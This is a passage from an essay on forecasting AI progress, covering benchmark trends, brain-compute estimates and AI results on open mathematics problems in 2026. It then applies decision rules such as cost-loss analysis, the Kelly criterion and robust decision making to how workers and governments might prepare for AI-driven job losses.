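A trend based on one set of tasks ends once models master them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* increases, passing 50 percent when the two are equal. Overlaps between benchmarks then make it possible to compare old and new models that were never tested on the same questions.

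On this scale, the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster who extended this line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models a year later. Every model that set a record during that year was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first of these just after the forecast date. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that date as the worst case for a trend forecast, so the small error is fairly reassuring.

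A small forecasting error after one year can grow into a large one. The best fit with one change in trend put the break in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Someone who projected the earlier rate from that point would be about a third of a unit too low after one year and a full unit too low after three, which is nearly twice the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

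The break is less certain than the two rates suggest. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. METR's data also point to faster progress from 2024, which adds some support, but both analyses cover many of the same models. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that people should then investigate in other ways.

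### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

All these trends track tasks that AI could already partly do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works reasonably well for such tasks and badly for those AI cannot do at all. His main evidence is how quickly descriptions of AI go out of date. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential 2013 paper on jobs and computerization that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could specify rules for it. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written such rules. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or general question answering.

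Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve may partly explain this. Suppose a model's underlying ability rises by the same amount every year but starts far below what a test requires.

| Year | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 88% | 6.5% |

The straight line would not reach 50 percent until about year 32. A forecaster who knew the curve's shape could do better, but with so few correct answers in the first two years, luck could hide the rise altogether.

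Erdil applies this criticism to an estimate that Daron Acemoglu made in 2024 of what AI would add to US output over ten years. The estimate multiplies a few numbers:

- Language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, measured by the wages paid for them.
- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23 percent of those, a share that comes from a study of computer vision. This leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
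- On these, employers would save about 30 percent of labor costs. Labor makes up about half of the total cost, so they would save 15 percent overall.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but not for AI ten years later, which should do many things that the models of 2024 could not. Because the estimate is a product, doubling all three of its inputs (the share of affected tasks, the share worth automating and the labor saving) would make it eight times as high, or 5.5 percent.

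Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade, and productivity figures so far are too noisy to test it. But its first two inputs depend on what AI can do and how much it costs, and both have been changing quickly. Holding those inputs fixed for ten years is a persistence forecast, and Erdil is right that it needs justification.

### Forecasting from the brain

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which proves that those tasks are possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so the brain uses about 10^24 operations to learn everything an adult knows. AI developers passed that amount around 2023, so on this view they mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

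Erdil estimates that evolution used at most about 10^45 operations to find an algorithm for human-level intelligence. AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total. He assumes that they are equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten between these two numbers. Their total should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten and gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

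The calculation is clear, but like Laplace's rule, it depends on how the forecaster spreads probability before seeing any evidence. Lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^40 would raise the result from 20 percent to 30 percent.

Forecasts from first principles also have a poor record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power by 2010. By his measure they did, but nobody had the software to make them think like people. Erdil's own example is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029. His prediction looks much more plausible now than it did for most of the years since, but that is partly why people remember it. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check how reliable the methods are, and that the influential models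 based on computing power lack independent validation. Farmer and Lafond could test their error bars on thousands of forecasts, but nobody can do that for the date of human-level AI, so a range of dates from such a model reflects its assumptions more than any record of success.

### Problems that had stayed open for decades

The simple historical pattern that failed most clearly in 2026 was that famous mathematics problems tend to stay open. Under Gott's rule, a problem that has been unsolved for 80 years has about a 1 percent chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson's rate for notable conjectures is even lower, at 1 in 170 a year.

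In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Within days, a Google DeepMind system settled nine more of Erdős's problems, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Fortune (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic employee announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. OpenAI followed with ten significant results, and Aaronson discusses several of them in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of these problems.

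People who followed the field closely were surprised too. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying in January that AI's ability was "about the level of a contest problem". In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still found no single world-beating breakthrough. Both descriptions were fair at the time, but Erdős's conjecture about distances was settled a month after the Quanta article.

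The long record of failure measured how hard these problems were for people. Like the inertness of xenon, it held until somebody tried something new. A forecaster in 2025 could have predicted the change, though not its date, because models had gone from school problems to Olympiad gold in a few years. Later results fit Erdil's March 2025 argument that scientific reasoning should be easier for AI than it looks, since evolution had much less time to make people good at it than at seeing and moving. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics and software are similar, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

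The number of solutions still has to be compared with the number of open problems. If a list contains 600 open problems, a rate of 1 in 170 a year would produce three or four solutions a year without any AI. Companies also choose which successes to announce. For both reasons, the nine Erdős problems are weaker evidence than the two famous conjectures. AI may also have first solved the problems that suited it best, so the rate in 2026 is an uncertain guide to the rate in 2027, even as the models improve.

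Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. Other mathematicians had verified the Jacobian counterexample by the next morning, and AI developers can train a model on many problems whose answers a computer can mark. Testing a new drug takes years of trials, so the speed of progress in mathematics is weak evidence about how quickly AI will cure diseases.

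## How should one act when the past may mislead?

People have to make plans about AI before they know whether its progress in mathematics is a guide to anything else. Users of weather forecasts face the same kind of problem on a smaller scale, and they have a simple rule for it. Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*. If the chance of the harm is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protection is worth buying when

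*p* > *C*/*L*.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If evacuation costs a tenth of what the hurricane would destroy, the governor should order it once the probability passes 10 percent, even if the hurricane will probably miss.

Someone in that position needs a probability, and a forecast of the most likely outcome is a poor substitute. Palmer and Richardson compared ECMWF's ensemble, which gives probabilities, with its single high-resolution forecast for predicting whether more than 5 millimeters of rain would fall in a day in Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, the single forecast was worse than knowing only how often that much rain usually falls. The economists' median forecast of 2.5 percent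 growth has the same weakness, because it is little help to anyone whose plans depend on a 5 percent chance of a different outcome.

Acting on low probabilities also produces many false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works out the villagers' costs in Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose about $60 of work, and a wolf would kill about $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms. In a simple model where people ignore warnings more often as false alarms increase, the best threshold for warning when protection is very cheap rises from near zero to 58 percent. Nobody knows how quickly real people lose patience, so the 58 percent is only illustrative.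 Roulston and Smith would have forecasters publish the probability and let the people who bear the costs decide.

### Doubt about the pattern itself

The rule also works if the doubt is about the pattern. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that a historical pattern still holds, in which case the chance of harm this year is 1 percent. If the pattern has broken, the chance is 30 percent. The total is

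0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. If it costs 1 and prevents 60 percent of a loss of 50, it saves 30 when the harm occurs, so it is worth buying if the probability of harm is above 1/30, or about 3.3 percent. The person's overall risk is higher than that, so they should buy protection even though they believe the pattern probably holds. A common mistake is to pick the likelier hypothesis and then plan as if it were certain. The person would then put the risk at 1 percent and buy no protection, ignoring the hypothesis they think unlikely, which accounts for more than three quarters of the total risk.

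In this example, going without protection costs an average of 1.95, slightly more than the average of 1.78 with it. The person should buy protection if they think the chance of a break is above about 8 percent. If the year passes without harm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a break from 10 to 7.3 percent, just under that threshold, and the risk of harm in the next year to 3.1 percent. If the harm does occur, the probability of a break rises to 77 percent. But a quiet year is only reassuring if conditions stay the same, so it is weaker evidence about the next year when much more capable AI models come out every few months.

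### Why ruin changes the sum

The cost-loss rule minimizes the average cost, which makes sense for losses that people can recover from. It can be badly wrong when a loss would make recovery impossible.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, studied a gambler with favorable odds who reinvests his winnings. Kelly pointed out that the gambler maximizes his expected capital by betting everything every time, but will then almost certainly go broke. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and he bets everything on heads at even odds, his expected capital grows by 20 percent per toss, but his chance of still having any money after ten tosses is 0.6^10, or about 1 in 165.

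Suppose instead he bets a fraction *f* of his capital on heads each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. Over a long series he wins 60 percent of the tosses, so the logarithm of his capital grows per toss by

0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*), which happens at *f* = 0.2. In general, the best fraction at even odds is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 tosses.

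| Share of capital bet each time | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 60% | $8.4 million | 2 cents |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

The averages keep rising because a few lucky gamblers become enormously rich. At 40 percent, the typical gambler loses money even though every bet is in his favor.

Most people don't work out for themselves how much to bet. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that landed heads 60 percent of the time. Winnings were capped at $250, and someone who steadily bet between 10 and 20 percent of their money would have had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the cap. Only 21 percent of the players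 reached it, while 28 percent went bust. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss at some point.

For anyone relying on a past pattern, leaving a margin for error matters more than finding the exact best bet. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that has landed heads 60 percent of the time. Betting 20 percent of his money on each toss gives the best growth rate if the pattern holds, but betting 10 percent still gives three quarters of that rate. If the coin really lands heads 55 percent of the time, betting 20 percent gives no growth. Doubt about the pattern also lowers the best bet. If there is a one in ten chance that the coin has changed and now lands heads only 30 percent of the time, the chance of heads on the next toss is 57 percent and the best bet is 14 percent.

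The same reasoning explains why people sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Suppose a family has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $90,000 of it. The average loss is $900, so by the cost-loss rule the family should refuse a policy that costs $1,500. But if it wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run, it should be willing to pay up to about $2,280.

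Kelly noted that his rule doesn't apply to a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. A loss doesn't shrink his later bets, so he should maximize his average winnings. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan 2016) shows that larger bets can also be rational for someone with money outside the game, so some of the players who risked all of their $25 may have had good reason to. Whether a loss is ruinous therefore depends on what else a person has. If a company bets wrongly on AI and fails, its employees and investors can move on, but if the whole world is at stake, nobody has anything else to fall back on.

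### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The examples so far have used known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. People can insure against risk, as Econlib explains. An insurer can price house fires from the records of many thousands of houses, but it has no such records for AI taking over clerical work.

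Many Bayesians reject the distinction because every choice implies a probability. A person who refuses the protection in the earlier example acts as if the risk were below 3.3 percent, even without a number in mind. Choices do imply probabilities, but two people can both say 10 percent when one has counted a thousand cases and the other is guessing. The one who is guessing should expect to change the number a lot, and should be more reluctant to make a choice that depends on it.

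One way to choose without probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Preparation | Cost if the pattern holds | Cost if it breaks | Regret if it holds | Regret if it breaks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
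| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Some | 3 | 20 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Full | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Here the rule favors some preparation. A more cautious rule, which looks only at the worst cost of each option, favors full preparation.

Minimax regret has two serious faults. It gives the same answer whether the chance of a break is one in two or one in a billion. It can also change its ranking of two options when a third, unwanted option is added. For example, if the third option is a bunker that costs 30 if the pattern holds and 2 if it breaks, the largest regrets become 48 for no preparation, 18 for some, 12 for full and 30 for the bunker. The rule now ranks full preparation above some preparation, although the costs of both are unchanged.

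It is often more useful to ask what someone would have to believe for each option to be best. If a break has probability *p*, the average costs in the table are 50*p* for no preparation, 3 + 17*p* for some, and 12 for full. Some preparation has the lowest average cost for any *p* between 9 and 53 percent. Two people who put the chance of a break at 15 and 50 percent should therefore both choose some preparation, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

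Researchers at RAND developed this idea into a method called robust decision making. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest asking which actions today would serve long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines as a situation where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to consequences. Analysts start with a plan, test it against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for common features among the futures where it fails.

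Analysts tested a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan, which had ignored climate change, against 200 simulated futures. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Nearly all of these expensive futures combined at least 10 percent less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The analysts then kept the agency's first steps but had it check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap passed a set size. That alone cut the number of expensive futures to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more in wet years cut it further, to 25.

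The counts depend on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, so 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. Comparisons between plans are more reliable, because each plan faced the same futures.

The method can also show that a disputed number hardly matters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government began to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Before Congress renewed the program in 2007, two government agencies concluded that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that the program would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. This showed, without predicting the next attack, that the agencies' conclusion depended on an unlikely assumption.

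### Objections to acting on small chances

The cost-loss rule seems to justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and a precaution would do as much harm as one death, the rule justifies the precaution whenever the probability of catastrophe is above one in eight billion, which nobody can tell from zero. Kelly's rule is even worse here. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who followed the rule strictly would give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of total ruin.

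One reply is that when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, a precaution is about as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. A ban on some line of AI research might prevent a disaster or might block the discovery that would have prevented one, and without evidence the two chances roughly cancel. Another reply is that money is limited, so even someone who takes tiny probabilities seriously has to spend it where it reduces the risk most. Neither reply fully solves the problem, and philosophers still argue about it. But the problem matters less for AI than people sometimes suggest, because those who worry most about AI usually put the chance of catastrophe at several percent or more. A critic who thinks that is too high should dispute the evidence for the estimate instead of objecting to small probabilities.

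Precautions can also cause deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule against taking risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. Suppose an AI system that diagnoses illness would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people. A year of further testing would halve that chance, which would save 250 lives on average, but 1,000 people whom the system would have saved would die during the delay. If the testing took a month instead, about 83 such people would die, and the testing would be well worth doing.

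Sarma and colleagues set out the same dispute for AI policy. Those who want early preparation argue that if AI advances slowly, the government will merely have hired experts and built testing laboratories too soon, but if AI advances quickly and the government isn't ready, the results could be severe. Their critics reply that badly designed rules favor large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The critics are right that such losses are easy to overlook. But their examples are mostly of restrictions, so they are a much weaker objection to measures like training experts, which restrict nobody. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions don't cost too much.

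Another objection is that the numbers are made up. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of harm after a break from 30 to 20 percent reduces the total risk from 3.9 to 2.9 percent and reverses the decision. A government that presented 3.9 percent as a finding would mislead people. Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust under these conditions. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, though. Roulston and Smith note that forecasters who say only "storm" or "no storm" are making hidden assumptions about their users' costs and patience. Invented numbers are useful for finding which estimates would have to change to reverse the decision, and for noticing when the decision is too close to call.

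### Acting now or waiting

People can sometimes delay deciding whether to protect against a loss. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to an organizer who can cancel Saturday's event on Thursday, cancel it on Friday for a higher fee, or go ahead.

Suppose bad weather would cost the organizer 100, and canceling costs 20 on Thursday and 30 on Friday. On Thursday the chance of bad weather is 30 percent, so the simple rule favors canceling at once. But suppose the organizer also knows that Friday's forecast will be much sharper, with a one in four chance that it puts the risk at 90 percent and a three in four chance that it puts it at 10 percent. Waiting then leads to one of two outcomes. In the first the organizer cancels and pays 30, and in the second they go ahead and lose 10 on average. The average cost of waiting is

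¼ × 30 + ¾ × 10 = 15,

which is less than 20. Waiting stops being worthwhile if Friday's fee is above 50, or if Friday's forecast is unlikely to be much better than Thursday's.

Jewson and colleagues tested a full version of this method on real temperature forecasts. It generally led to better decisions than simpler rules, though for some costs one of them did better. The method requires estimating how much the next forecast will improve. Weather services can do this from thousands of past forecasts, but for AI, people have to guess. They should be especially wary of waiting if the evidence may arrive at the same time as the harm.

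Starting with a measure that can be expanded later is often better than acting fully now or waiting. Jewson and colleagues mention a sea wall that a town builds now and raises if projections get worse, although building in two stages probably costs more. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends a similar approach to AI, with early action that governments can scale up and rules that respond quickly to change. Policies can also loosen automatically. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve in climate policy that keeps emission cuts from becoming too expensive.

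People who plan to react later should decide in advance what evidence they will react to, because when it arrives they may have reasons to explain it away. They also have to set the trigger early enough to leave time for the response. If an indicator doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 800, a response that takes three years has to start at 100, when the indicator still looks harmless.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long AI timelines if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if more than half of AI research is automated. METR's tests can't reliably show whether the first trigger has been met, because they become unreliable above about 16 hours.

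They also doubt that triggers should set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and crossed many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. People argue about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The water agency could commit itself in advance because it knew how to measure a shortage and what to do about one. For less familiar dangers, a trigger that requires officials to make and publish a decision within, say, 60 days seems more realistic.

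The right trigger for action also depends on the harm. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so safety measures should be based on what models can do in tests, but help for workers can be based on what happens to jobs.

### One worker's choice

A 25-year-old accounting assistant might wonder whether to prepare for losing her job to AI. She thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the historical pattern will hold, in which case she has a 5 percent chance of a long spell without comparable work in the next five years. She thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the pattern will break, which would raise her risk to 40 percent. Her total risk is about 10 percent, and she expects such a spell to cost her $60,000.

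A $2,000 evening course that would halve this loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 6.7 percent, so she should take it. A full-time degree would cost $80,000, including lost wages. That is more than the whole loss, so the risk from AI alone can't justify it.

The case for waiting is that she doesn't know which skills will stay valuable. If there is an even chance that AI soon learns whatever the course teaches, the course averts only a quarter of the loss on average, and the threshold rises to 13.3 percent, above her risk. Two more years of experience might protect her better, since the payroll data show no comparable fall in employment among experienced workers. She also has a reason not to quit, because the same data show that employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed those they already employ. She may therefore be more likely to keep her current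 job than to find another.

Savings are useful whichever skills AI learns. If a worker puts aside six months of expenses and never needs them, she still has the money and has only delayed spending it. Savings also protect her from ruin, such as losing her home during a few months without pay. She could start by saving, take a course only if it would help her in her current job anyway, and look seriously at other occupations if her employer stops replacing assistants like her when they leave.

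### One government's choice

A government has to decide whether to build a support system for workers who lose their jobs to AI. With unemployment at 4 percent, as in the US, it has good reasons to wait. It doesn't know which workers will need help, it might spend money retraining people for tasks that AI learns to do next, and voters rarely let governments withdraw a benefit once it exists. The money could also help people who are poor now.

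The main reason to act early is that some responses take years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues think that economic policy can mostly respond to observed effects, but they point out that benefit systems and retraining programs take years of legislation and administrative work. A government that started only after mass layoffs would leave workers unprotected when they needed help most. The areas hit by Chinese imports were still depressed a decade later, so the harm from a slow response could be lasting.

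Suppose a wave of job losses would do $200 billion of harm, and a full support system would cost $2 billion and avert a tenth of that harm. The system is worth building if the chance of the wave is above 10 percent. Using the same risks as before, 1 percent if the pattern holds and 30 percent if it has broken, an official who gives a break a 10 percent chance puts the overall risk at 3.9 percent and waits, while one who gives it a 40 percent chance puts the risk at 12.6 percent and builds the system. But drafting the law and testing the payment software might cost only $200 million and, by making help arrive sooner, avert a twentieth of the harm. The threshold for that is 2 percent, so both officials should do it now without waiting to settle their disagreement.

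The law could raise benefits automatically when employment falls. American states already extend unemployment benefits this way when their unemployment rates pass set levels. A drop of two percentage points within a year in the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs would be enough of a trigger. An ordinary recession might cause such a drop, but those workers would need the money too. A fall in employment that lasted five years or more would show that AI had broken the historical pattern, but if that were the trigger, the help would come too late.
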